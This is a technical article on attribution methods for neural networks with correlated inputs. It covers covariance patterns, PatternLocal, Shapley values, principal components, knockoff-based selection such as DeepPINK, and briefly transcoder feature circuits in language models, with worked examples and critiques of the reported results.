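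Better training would not remove the other effects. The plain gradient would still have almost no correlation with the contributions of temperature anomalies, because it measures something else. The best classifier for the images with a distractor would still give weight to the upper right corner. Gradient times input would still depend on whether high numbers stand for bright or dark pixels. These effects come from the choice of score and how people interpret it, so getting the same ranking after retraining would not show that they had gone away.

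## Can the input covariance be built into the score?

Gradients and path weights leave out the covariances between inputs. The simplest way to include them is to multiply the scores by the inputs' covariance matrix Σ, which has the variance of each input on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of inputs elsewhere.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed this for linear models in 2014. They contrast a backward model, which predicts the target from the inputs, with a forward model, which describes each input as a multiple of the backward model's output plus noise:

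xᵢ = aᵢ · f(x) + noise.

The multiple aᵢ is the slope from regressing the input on the output, Cov(xᵢ, f)/Var(f). The denominator is the same for every input, so a comparison between inputs needs only the covariances. For a linear model with weights w, these are

pattern = Σw.

In the noise-cancelling example, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z and η are each 1 or −1. The variances are 2 and 1, the covariance is 1, and the weights are (1, −1). The pattern is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 − 1 = 0 for x₂.

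Wilming and colleagues show that the same cancellation happens in their Gaussian classifier, whose weights are proportional to 1 and −c·s₁/s₂. The suppressor's score is

c·s₁·s₂ · 1 + s₂² · (−c·s₁/s₂) = 0

for any correlation and any variances. They use the covariance within each class. Using the covariance over both classes together adds 1 to the variance of x₁, which raises the score of x₁ but leaves the suppressor at zero.

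The cancellation follows from the form of the best weights, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). Multiplying them by Σ gives the pattern μ₁ − μ₂, the difference between the class means, which can be computed without the classifier.

The same is true of a perfectly trained non-linear network. If its output is the average target for cases with the given inputs, its errors don't covary with any input, so Cov(xᵢ, f) equals Cov(xᵢ, target). The pattern then describes only the data. It is informative about a network only where the network falls short of the best possible one.

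### Extending the pattern to MLPs

Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, connects the pattern to the gradient of a non-linear model. If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution,

Cov(x, f(x)) = Σ · (mean of ∇f(x)).

With one standard normal input, the proof is a single integration by parts. The normal density p satisfies p′(x) = −x·p(x), so the average of x·f(x) is −∫ f(x)p′(x) dx, which equals ∫ f′(x)p(x) dx, the mean slope. We can write several correlated inputs as weighted sums of independent normal variables and apply the result to each of those variables. The proof still holds for ReLU networks, despite their kinks, because cases almost never fall exactly on a kink.

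The example network has a mean gradient of (0, 1.5) when its inputs are normal with mean zero. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is r, the adjusted scores are

- x₁: 0 + r · 1.5
- x₂: r · 0 + 1.5

This gives scores of (0, 1.5) when the correlation is 0 and (1.35, 1.5) when it is 0.9. The 1.35 is the slope found earlier for predicting the output from x₁ alone. It includes the effect of x₂, which rises by 0.9 on average when x₁ rises by 1, whether or not x₁ causes that rise.

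The adjustment also works for some path-weight scores. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and data symmetric around zero, the mean gradient is half the connection-weight score. Multiplying half of (0, 3) by Σ gives the same (1.35, 1.5). Under these conditions, the result equals each input's covariance with the output even if the data aren't normal, because relu(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and |z|/2 has zero covariance with every input.

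The two sides of Stein's lemma can differ when the data aren't normal. Suppose x₁ is standard normal and x₂ always equals x₁². The functions x₂ and x₁² then agree on every case, so the covariance of the inputs with the output is (0, 2) for both. But Σ times the mean gradient is (0, 2) for the first function and (0, 0) for the second. Computing the covariance directly from the cases is safer and needs no gradients.

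### What the adjustment repairs

The covariance with the output depends only on the outputs for real cases, so two networks that agree on all of them get the same scores, however different their weights are. If the matching thermometers' readings have a variance of 1, every entry of Σ is 1. Multiplying by Σ then turns the gradients (3, 0), (0, 3) and (10, −7) all into (3, 3), which removes the differences caused by the random starting weights.

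The pattern is also less sensitive to noise than the coefficients when inputs are near-copies. In the linear regression with 100 cases and a correlation of 0.99, noise in the target gave each coefficient a standard error of 0.71, whereas the standard error for the pattern is 0.10 at every correlation. Multiplying by Σ shrinks the poorly determined part of the coefficients because that part lies in a direction where the inputs hardly vary.

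With the adjustment, an important quantity also no longer ranks low just because its weight is split among many copies. When ten near-copies of s had weights of 0.3 each and u had a weight of 0.5, u ranked first by weight. The pattern gives each copy about 3 and u still 0.5. But the scores no longer divide the credit among the copies, so adding up the ten copies' scores would count s ten times.

Units still affect the result, but in the opposite direction. Switching height from centimetres to metres divides its pattern by 100 instead of multiplying it by 100. Standardising the inputs again solves the problem.

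A covariance also misses effects that change direction. In the absolute-value network, relu(x) + relu(−x), x scores zero if it is symmetric around zero, just as it did with the connection-weight score. The two coin tosses score zero for a similar reason.

### Credit for an input the network ignores

Suppose the dataset has a third standardised input, x₃, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₂. The example network doesn't use x₃ at all, so changing it can never change the output. Its adjusted score is nevertheless 0.8 · 1.5 = 1.2. With a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, the scores break down as follows:

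| Input | Mean gradient | Added through the other inputs | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| x₂ | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| x₃ (ignored) | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

If x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, x₁ would score 0 and the ignored input would rank above it, even though the network responds to x₁ in most cases.

The 1.2 is correct as a measure of association, since someone who knew only x₃ could use that input to forecast the output. It would badly mislead an engineer who wanted to know which sensor failures the network can tolerate. This problem is hard to avoid, because if the scores of the matching thermometers don't depend on how the network splits its weights between them, both must get the same score, even when the network reads only one.

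Multiplying each weight by the input's pattern restores the zero for x₃. In a linear model these products add up to the variance of the output, but they can't always be read as shares of it because some can be negative. With standardised inputs, weights of 1 and −0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the products are 0.60 and −0.15. The products also depend, again, on how training split the weights. For the thermometers, weights of (3, 0) give products of 9 and 0, while weights of (10, −7) give 30 and −21.

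Reporting the first two columns of the table separately preserves more information than combining them. The mean gradient shows which inputs the network responds to, and the second column shows how much of the adjusted score comes from inputs that vary together.

### Derivatives for dependent inputs

Engineers who work with simulations face the same difficulty. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the things that standard explanation methods handle poorly. *Derivative Formulas and Gradient of Functions with Non-Independent Variables* (Lamboni, 2023) builds the dependence between inputs into the derivative itself, so the result applies to single cases as well as averages.

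The method writes the other inputs as a function of the chosen one and some independent noise. For two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ,

x₂ = ρx₁ + √(1 − ρ²) · z,

where z is independent of x₁. If x₁ rises by one unit and z stays fixed, x₂ rises by ρ. By the chain rule, the dependent derivative for x₁ is

∂f/∂x₁ + ρ · ∂f/∂x₂.

The derivative for x₂ comes from the same steps with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The vector of both derivatives equals the correlation matrix times the ordinary gradient. In the example network with ρ = 0.9, the gradient (2, 1) at the input (2, 1) becomes (2.9, 2.8), and the gradient (0, 3) at (1, 2) becomes (2.7, 3). The average over all cases is (1.35, 1.5), as before.

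Lamboni considers using one equation for both inputs, so that a one-unit rise in x₂ would go with a rise of 1/ρ in x₁. The derivatives would then depend on which input the equation started from, and they would not reduce to the ordinary gradient when the inputs are independent. A separate equation for each input avoids both problems.

The method can also handle dependence that a covariance matrix misses. One of Lamboni's examples has three normal variables restricted to a ball, so that x₁² + x₂² + x₃² is at most c. The variables are uncorrelated, but a large x₁ leaves less room for the other two. For the function x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the dependent derivative with respect to x₁ is

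2x₁ · (1 − (x₂² + x₃²)/(c − x₁²)).

At (1, 1, 1) with c = 4, this is 0.67, compared with an ordinary derivative of 2. The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are all zero, so multiplying by it could not produce this change. However, the method needs the full joint distribution of the inputs, which is much harder to estimate than their covariances.

Lamboni warns that moving one input partly moves the others, so the effect may also be due to them. The dependent derivatives therefore overlap and can't be added like ordinary partial derivatives. To approximate a function near a point, Lamboni defines a separate "gradient". With two inputs, this is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the squared correlation matrix.

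That second quantity would make a poor importance score because it enlarges the directions in which the inputs hardly vary. At (2, 1) in the example network, it is about (50, −50). Anyone using a "gradient for dependent inputs" needs to check whether the formula multiplies or divides by the correlations.

### Patterns for single predictions

Kindermans and colleagues extended the pattern to deep networks in 2018 with PatternNet and PatternAttribution, but these showed weaknesses on the non-linear XAI-TRIS images. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* proposes a different extension, PatternLocal, which treats the network as approximately linear around one case:

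1. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs near the case, using LIME, a related method or the gradient. Call its weights w.
2. Compute this linear model's output, wᵀx, for the training cases.
3. Give each training case a weight that falls with its distance from the case being explained. The function that sets these weights is called a kernel.
4. Regress each input on the linear model's output, using those weights. The slopes are the scores.

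The slope for input i is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, wᵀx) / (Var(wᵀx) + λ),

where the covariance and variance use the kernel weights and λ is a penalty that keeps the slopes small. In this version, which has a squared penalty, λ rescales every score by the same factor and can't change their ranking. The regression uses the linear model's output instead of the true target because the aim is to explain the network. With the true target, it would explain only the task.

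The paper's worked example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor, d:

- x₁ = s₁ + d
- x₂ = s₂ − d
- x₃ = d

The class is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier recovers the signals and takes the sign of their product, (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

For a case with s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 1, the inputs are (2, 1, 1). The gradient of the product is (2, 1, −1), so x₃ scores as high in magnitude as x₂. If all three sources have a variance of 1, multiplying by the covariance matrix gives

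- x₁: 2·2 − 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 2
- x₂: −1·2 + 2·1 − 1·(−1) = 1
- x₃: 1·2 − 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0

The paper presents this zero as holding for any kernel that depends only on distance, but its derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. A kernel changes them. With a bell-shaped kernel of a given standard deviation, and the scores rescaled so that x₁ always gets 2, the results are:

| Kernel's standard deviation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
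|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.12 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.27 | −0.36 |
| very small | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A very narrow kernel returns the gradient, so it assigns importance to the suppressor, x₃. Selecting cases with similar x₁ and x₂ amounts to knowing x₁ and x₂, and once they are known, x₃ is informative about the class, which is also why suppressors are useful. A wide kernel removes the suppressor's importance, but it also assigns importance to unused inputs that are correlated with used ones. The width of the kernel therefore sets a compromise between the two errors.

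Giving credit to x₁ and x₂ but not x₃ also conflicts with the statistical association property. As with the two coin tosses, no input on its own is related to the class, so the property would require zero credit for all three.

### How well does PatternLocal work?

On XAI-TRIS, the paper compared methods for explaining an MLP with four hidden layers, trained on 64 × 64 pixel images. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on whether two shapes had the same sign, and when the shapes varied in position and rotation on white noise. When such shapes appeared on correlated noise, it beat the other attribution methods but was no better than edge detectors, and sometimes worse.

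The most direct test of the suppressor problem gradually changed the background of the two-shape task from white to correlated noise while keeping the signal strength fixed. As the share of correlated noise grew, every method got worse except PatternLocal, which stayed about the same. This is good evidence that PatternLocal's stable performance comes from its use of the covariances.

The results on brain images are weaker. The dataset has 7,500 brain-scan slices with artificial lesions, and a convolutional network classified the lesions as regular or irregular in shape. The paper reports two errors. Distance error measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the greatest distance in the image. Mass error is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions. Lower is better for both:

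| Method | Distance error, whole map | Mass error, whole map | Distance error, top scores | Mass error, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

On the whole map, PatternLocal beat only LIME, and even the edge detectors had lower errors. The paper then kept only scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, on the grounds that people look mainly at the most important regions. With this cutoff, PatternLocal had the lowest distance error, but integrated gradients put much more of its importance inside the lesions on average. The results for integrated gradients varied greatly between images. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" does not fit these numbers.

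Part of the difficulty is resolution, because the 2,500 training images, with 16,384 pixels each, were too few to estimate covariances between single pixels near every case. PatternLocal and LIME therefore scored patches of pixels, which can't follow the edge of a lesion exactly, while the gradient methods scored single pixels.

PatternLocal needs representative training data around each case, which may be unavailable for private medical records. It also needs each input to mean the same thing from case to case, as in aligned brain scans, where a given pixel shows roughly the same part of the brain. Holiday photographs don't meet this requirement, because a given pixel can show anything.

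Tuning is a more serious obstacle. For each dataset, the researchers tried 200 combinations of PatternLocal's settings, including the kernel's width, and chose the one whose scores came closest to the known answers on a validation set. Someone with real data has no such answers to tune against, so PatternLocal would lose the advantage that tuning gave it over the plain gradient, which had no settings to tune.

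### Conditioning on the other inputs

Observational Shapley values use the dependence between inputs in another way, by filling in missing inputs from cases that match the known ones. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, derive them exactly for linear models with correlated normal inputs. For two standardised inputs with weights β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ, their formula reduces to

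score₁ = ½(β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁ + ½β₁(x₁ − ρx₂).

The first bracket is the dependent derivative, which applies when x₁ becomes known first. The second bracket is the part of x₁ that x₂ doesn't predict, which is all x₁ can add once x₂ is known. The observational Shapley value is the average of the two.

A suppressor's Shapley value is therefore not zero, because the first term vanishes, as in the pattern, but the second doesn't. For an ignored input that is correlated with a used one, the first term is nonzero and the second is zero. If a model computes 1.5x₂ and ignores x₃, with a correlation of 0.8 and both inputs equal to 1, x₃ gets ½ · 0.8 · 1.5 = 0.6 and x₂ gets the remaining 0.9. The pattern would give them 1.2 and 1.5. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the output and its average, so they divide the shared credit, whereas the pattern counts it twice.

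When two inputs have a correlation of 1, they split the credit evenly. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which an input with a coefficient of zero scores as high as the correlated input that the model uses.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) states that the observational and interventional versions agree when inputs are uncorrelated. This is true for jointly normal inputs, but in general the inputs must be independent. For example, if x₂ always equals x₁² and the model outputs x₂, then x₁ = 2 implies an output of 4. The observational version therefore gives x₁ credit, even if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated.

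The pattern also takes much less computation than the exact Shapley formula. It needs one matrix multiplication, while the formula adds up terms for every subset of the other inputs, or 524,288 subsets per input when there are 20 inputs. The formula also inverts parts of the covariance matrix, so it fails when inputs are exact copies of each other and becomes unstable when they are near-copies.

The contribution of dependence between inputs can be reported separately, as with the adjusted gradient. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) does this for the function x₁ + x₂ + a·x₁x₂, with standard normal inputs. At (1, 1), with a = 1 and a correlation of 0.9, each input scores 1.05, of which 0.90 comes from dependence. For x₃ in the linear model, the same calculation attributes the entire 0.6 to dependence, so the reader can see that the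 model never used x₃.

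## Can the inputs be grouped, decorrelated or tested against copies?

An analyst can also keep the same importance score and change the inputs, by scoring correlated inputs as one unit, replacing them with uncorrelated combinations, or comparing each input with an artificial copy of itself.

### Scoring inputs together

The simplest group score is the sum of the members' scores. If ten near-copies of s each have a gradient of 0.3 and u has a gradient of 0.5, the group scores 3 and u correctly ranks second instead of first.

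If the signs are kept, the sum of the gradients is the rate at which the output changes when every member rises by the same amount. For the matching thermometers, this is the only kind of change in the data, so all four networks get the same total. Adding magnitudes gives a different result:

| Network | Gradient | Signed total | Total of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu(3x₁) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
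| relu(3x₂) | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| relu(1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 3 |
| relu(10x₁ − 7x₂) | (10, −7) | 3 | 17 |

The 17 is still useful for bounding the effect of measurement error. If each thermometer could be off by a small amount in either direction, the output could be off by up to 17 times that amount.

A group's score also depends on whether its inputs' gradients are added before or after taking absolute values and averaging. In the example network with independent standard normal inputs, adding the mean absolute gradients of 1.20 and 1.50 gives 2.70. Adding the two partial derivatives within each case, then averaging the absolute values of the sums, gives 1.50, because the two derivatives cancel whenever only h₂ is on.

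Signed totals also assume that the inputs in a group rise together. If x₂ always equals −x₁, the functions 3x₁ and −3x₂ give the same output on every real case, but their totals are 3 and −3. Reversing the sign of x₂ before adding makes both totals 3.

For methods that remove inputs and measure the effect, the sum of the individual scores can differ from the score for removing the whole group. Suppose two detectors have both fired, and either one is enough to sound an alarm. Removing one detector changes nothing, so the individual scores add up to 0, even though removing both silences the alarm. If the alarm needs both detectors, removing either one silences it, so adding the individual scores counts the same alarm twice.

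### Five groups of fog data

Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, found large discrepancies of this kind in FogNet, a convolutional network that forecasts a day ahead whether visibility at an airport on the Texas coast will drop below 6,400 metres. Its input is 384 maps of 32 × 32 cells, or 393,216 numbers. The team sorted the maps into five groups by physical meaning, then measured permutation importance for patches within a map, for whole maps and for whole groups.

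The group with surface moisture and vertical air movement ranked first when the scores of patches or maps were added up, but last when the groups were scored directly. The group with temperature and humidity at different heights scored almost nothing when scored in patches but a substantial amount when scored as a whole.

Krell and colleagues explain the second result by noting that fog often forms under an inversion, where the air gets warmer with height. An inversion is visible in the whole temperature profile but not in the temperature of any single layer of air. They recommend trying several groupings and treating each as a different question about the network.

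The explanation is plausible, but there were no true scores to check it against. Permutation, a Shapley method and retraining without each group also ranked the five groups differently. Only 67 of the 2,228 test cases were fog, so the scores may be noisy. Three patch-level runs, each taking 80 hours, identified different patches as important, although the totals for each map were fairly consistent.

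The study didn't use gradients. Adding the signed gradients of a group's inputs would give the same result as scoring the group directly, because the sum is the derivative when all the inputs change equally. But it could miss the inversion. If x₁ is the temperature near the ground, x₂ is the temperature higher up, and the network responds to x₂ − x₁, the gradient is (−1, 1). The signed sum is zero because warming both layers equally leaves the inversion unchanged. Adding the magnitudes would give 2.

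Grouping also does not remove correlations between groups. For instance, a temperature inversion suppresses the mixing of air, so the temperature group is correlated with the wind and turbulence groups.

### Uncorrelated components

Instead of adding up scores, an analyst can rewrite the inputs as combinations of new variables that are uncorrelated:

xᵢ = Aᵢ₁c₁ + Aᵢ₂c₂ + …

By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to a new variable is

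∂y/∂cⱼ = A₁ⱼ · ∂y/∂x₁ + A₂ⱼ · ∂y/∂x₂ + …,

or Aᵀ∇y in matrix form. The network itself doesn't change.

Principal components are the most common choice. They are uncorrelated combinations of the inputs, at right angles to each other, and the first has the largest possible variance. For two standardised inputs with a positive correlation r, they are

- the sum, c₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1 + r
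- the difference, c₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, with variance 1 − r

Solving for the inputs gives x₁ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2 and x₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2. The mean gradient of the example network, (0, 1.5), therefore becomes (0 + 1.5)/√2 = 1.06 for the sum and (1.5 − 0)/√2 = 1.06 for the difference. With a correlation of 0.9, real cases vary far more in the sum than in the difference, which shows once each gradient is multiplied by its component's standard deviation:

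| Component | Mean gradient | Standard deviation | Mean gradient per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| difference | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

In the thermometer example, scaling gives all four networks the same scores. If the readings have a variance of 1, the scaled score for the sum is 3 in each network. The gradients along the difference range from −12.0 to 2.1, but the difference never varies, so its scaled score is always 0.

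The connection-weight score follows the same rule for changing coordinates, but Garson's score does not. Even after scaling, the version of Garson's score that keeps the output weights gives the sum only 31% and the difference 69%. The unit h₂ responds only to the difference, and Garson's method does not account for how small that unit's incoming weights have become.

Dropping components with little variance can remove the signal. In the noise-cancelling example, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η. If the noise η has a variance of 100, the second component accounts for only 0.25% of the total variance. But a network that computes x₁ − x₂ has a scaled gradient of 1.00 along that component and 0.05 along the first, so dropping the second component would discard almost everything the network uses.

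Uncorrelated components may still depend on each other. If x₂ = x₁² and the two are uncorrelated, converting them to principal components changes nothing, so the gradients stay as arbitrary as before.

A further difficulty is that the inputs can be decorrelated in many ways. Once the new variables all have a variance of 1, which statisticians call whitening, any rotation of them is also uncorrelated. Here are four choices for the example network at a correlation of 0.9:

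| New variables, each scaled to variance 1 | Score of the first | Score of the second |
|---|---|---|
| the sum and the difference | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| x₁, and the part of x₂ that x₁ doesn't predict | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| x₂, and the part of x₁ that x₂ doesn't predict | 1.50 | 0 |
| two blends as close as possible to x₁ and x₂ | 0.80 | 1.27 |

In every row, the squares of the scores add up to 2.25, a total set by the network and the data. The analyst's choice of variables only changes how that total is divided. The 1.35 is also the covariance-adjusted score for x₁, so putting an input first gives it credit for everything it shares with the others.

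The new variables may also mean nothing to the user. The sum of two thermometer readings makes sense, but a doctor can do little with a high importance score for 0.4 times age plus 0.3 times blood pressure minus 0.5 times weight.

### Artificial copies as controls

Both grouping and decorrelating give up on scores for the original inputs. Knockoffs keep them. A knockoff is an artificial input that imitates a real one and serves as its control, much as a placebo does in a drug trial. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, extended the idea from linear models to any model. They require two things:

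- Swapping any of the inputs with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.
- Once the real inputs are known, the knockoffs add no information about the target. Making them without looking at the target guarantees this.

If an input is independent of all the others, a fresh random draw from its distribution can serve as its knockoff. If it is correlated with other inputs, its knockoff must have the same correlations with them. For two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the knockoff of x₁ must therefore have a correlation of 0.9 with x₂. Its correlation with x₁ can be lower, but no lower than 0.8 if each input has the same correlation with its own knockoff.

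A shuffled copy would be a worse control than a knockoff. Suppose x₂ affects the target and x₃ does not, but the two have a correlation of 0.8. Training may put some weight on x₃ as a stand-in for x₂. A shuffled copy of x₃ has no correlation with x₂, so x₃ would tend to score higher than the copy and look useful. A knockoff of x₃ is as good a stand-in for x₂ as x₃ is.

The selection procedure has three steps:

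1. Train a model on the real inputs and the knockoffs together.
2. For each input, subtract the knockoff's importance from the input's own. Call the result Wⱼ.
3. Select every input with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of inputs with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

A useless input is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it, so the number of large negative results estimates how many useless inputs are among the large positive ones. If 20 inputs reach t and 3 fall to −t or below, the ratio is (1 + 3)/20, or 20%. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of useless inputs among those selected, at or below q. This holds for any sample size and any relationship between the inputs and the target, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the inputs.

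An input is "useless" here if it is independent of the target once all the others are known. By this standard, a suppressor and both coin tosses are true discoveries, contrary to the statistical association property. Each of two matching thermometers is useless because the other makes it redundant. Candès and colleagues give a similar example, in which the target depends on X₁ + X₂ and a third input equals X₁ − X₂. Any two of the three inputs determine the remaining one, so all three count as useless.

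### Pairing inputs with copies in an MLP

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, combined knockoffs with a path-weight score. They first fed the inputs and knockoffs into an ordinary MLP, but it often found few of the true inputs or none. They then added a layer in which each input competes directly with its own knockoff x̃ⱼ:

filterⱼ = zⱼxⱼ + z̃ⱼx̃ⱼ.

The two weights start out equal. The filters feed an MLP with two hidden layers of ReLU units. If wⱼ is the sum over all routes from filter j to the output of the products of their weights, then

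Zⱼ = zⱼwⱼ,  Z̃ⱼ = z̃ⱼwⱼ  and  Wⱼ = Zⱼ² − Z̃ⱼ².

Zⱼ and Z̃ⱼ are the connection-weight scores of the input and its knockoff. Suppose the filters feed into the example network, and training gives x₂ a filter weight of 0.9 and its knockoff 0.3. The connection-weight score from the second filter is 3, so Z₂ = 2.7, Z̃₂ = 0.9 and W₂ = 2.7² − 0.9² = 6.48. The routes for x₁ cancel, so W₁ is 0 whatever its filter weights are, and the procedure can never select x₁.

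Flaws in the score therefore lead to missed discoveries, not to extra false ones. *SelectPFN* (2026), a later paper on choosing inputs, notes that the validity of knockoffs doesn't depend on the model, while their power, the share of true inputs they find, depends entirely on the score.

Lu and colleagues tested DeepPINK on 1,000 simulated cases at a time, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. One target was a linear function of 30 inputs plus noise, and the other was half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 inputs plus noise. These were the shares of true inputs found:

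| Number of inputs | DeepPINK, linear | Plain MLP, linear | DeepPINK, cubic | Plain MLP, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 200 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 40% | 100% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 97% | 43% | 100% | 31% |

DeepPINK's false discovery rate never exceeded 13%, but the test was easy in two ways. The cube of a weighted sum always rises with the sum, so each true input pushes the target in only one direction, which suits a signed score. The inputs were also only mildly correlated, at about −0.4 between neighbours and zero between other inputs, because the setting of 0.5 for neighbouring inputs applied to the inverse of the covariance matrix.

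### Harder tests of DeepPINK

Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, tested much stronger correlations. They simulated 20,000 cases with 500 inputs, of which 100 were real, and placed each real input between useless neighbours. When the correlation between neighbours reached 0.8, DeepPINK selected no inputs, so it missed all the real ones but kept to its false discovery limit, as did every other method in the test.

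Some loss of power is unavoidable when inputs are strongly correlated, because an input's importance is hard to distinguish from that of a nearly identical control. If two inputs have a correlation r of at least 0.5, and each has the same correlation with its own knockoff, that second correlation is at least 2r − 1. This minimum is 0.8 when r is 0.9, and 0.98 when r is 0.99.

GRIP2, their own method, scores an input by the overall size of its first-layer weights, averaged over many strengths and shapes of penalty during a single training run. It also penalises the later weights, because otherwise training could reduce the first penalty through the kind of rescaling that distorts Garson's score. GRIP2 did best at the highest correlation. Averaging the other methods over several random starts improved them little.

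Zou and Tian also looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs, with a limit of 5%, and compared the results with a list of known mutations:

| Method | Share of known mutations found |
|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 22% |
| lasso | 19% |
| Shapley values | 7% |
| mean absolute gradient | 0.7% |
| DeepPINK | 0% |

GRIP2 and the lasso differ by about one standard error. DeepPINK's zero may partly reflect the 5% limit. Lu and colleagues had used the same database with a limit of 20%, and for one drug DeepPINK found 18 mutations, all of them on the list. At 5%, the formula above can't select anything unless at least 20 inputs reach the threshold, since 1/20 is 5%. If only those 18 mutations reached it, the result would be zero even though all of them were correct.

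### Gradients or path weights?

*DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) also used knockoffs to compare gradient and path-weight scores, computing both from the same networks trained with paired inputs. In the simulations, five of 50 genes affected the target. With a polynomial target, path weights did better and found about 80% of the true genes when the signal was strong. With a target that mixed several kinds of curve, gradients found nearly all of the true genes, while path weights found only 40% to 60%.

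An input and its knockoff reach the network through the same filter, so both scores are positive when the input has the larger filter weight and negative when the knockoff does. The scores can differ only in magnitude, and the slopes of the activation functions contribute to that difference.

Ge and Lu suggest that path weights suit curves with the same shape everywhere, while gradients suit effects that vary from place to place. But they describe the polynomial target in their experiment as one that should favour gradients, so they seem to have arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. Their advice to compute both scores and check whether they agree is sensible even if the explanation is wrong.

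### Are the copies good enough?

All of this depends on the quality of the knockoffs, which are hard to make well because the joint distribution of real inputs is seldom known. On smartphone sensor data, where Zou and Tian could make only approximate knockoffs, DeepPINK often exceeded its false discovery limit.

*Novel Knockoff Generation and Importance Measures with Heterogeneous Data* (Mason and Fei, 2025) compared several ways of making knockoffs. The inputs were chemical marks on mouse DNA, and the targets were artificial. Knockoffs from generative adversarial networks, which learn to imitate data, consistently exceeded the limit, even with linear targets. Knockoffs that matched only the means and covariances stayed within it with linear targets but exceeded it with non-linear ones. Of the scores tested, the mean absolute gradient of a neural network stayed within the limit most reliably.

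Matching covariances isn't enough for an uncorrelated pair such as x₁ and x₂ = x₁², because a knockoff of x₂ can match every covariance and still be unrelated to x₁. If the target depends on x₁², the real x₂ will score much higher than its knockoff, even though x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known.

Ge and Lu made their knockoffs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step. The algorithm they print starts each copy from fresh noise and doesn't use the real values of the case being copied. Copies made this way would be unrelated to that case's other inputs, so they would fail as controls for the same reason as shuffled copies. In the simulations Ge and Lu discuss, the false discovery rate stayed near or below the limit, but they acknowledge that approximate copies can raise it.

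Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, return to multiplying all the weight matrices, without DeepPINK's paired layer. They also retrain the network several times and keep the inputs selected in at least half the runs, which brought false discoveries close to zero in many of their simulations. The inputs in these simulations were independent, so the results don't show how the method handles correlation. Even with independent inputs, false discoveries could exceed the 10% limit when the inputs had skewed distributions.

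Better knockoff copies would not help with nearly interchangeable inputs, which Zou and Tian say remain ambiguous under their method too. For two thermometers that always give identical readings, each knockoff must equal its original, so the procedure can select neither. Testing the thermometers as a group avoids this, because only whole groups then have to be interchangeable with their knockoffs. If the thermometers are unrelated to the other inputs, a fresh pair of identical readings is a valid control. The procedure can then detect that temperature matters without attributing the effect to either thermometer.

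## Does the problem return when weights are read between learned features in language models?

Researchers who study language models are again multiplying connection weights, now to trace how learned features affect one another rather than how an input affects the output. The new scores have some of the same faults as the older ones, plus another that comes from how a network stores its features.

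### From neurons to features

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. Some layers are MLPs, and others are attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. A single hidden unit in an MLP often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes its weights hard to interpret.

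Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider MLP with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce the original MLP's output while keeping most of its hidden units off. Each hidden unit is a feature, with an input direction e (its incoming weights) and an output direction d (its outgoing weights). If feature i has the value zᵢ, its direct contribution to the total of feature j in a later layer is

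zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ).

The bracket is a sum of products of weights, with one product for each number in the residual stream, so it is a connection-weight score in which those numbers are the hidden units. This direct route is linear apart from a normalising step, so the slopes whose omission caused problems for the older score are all 1 here.

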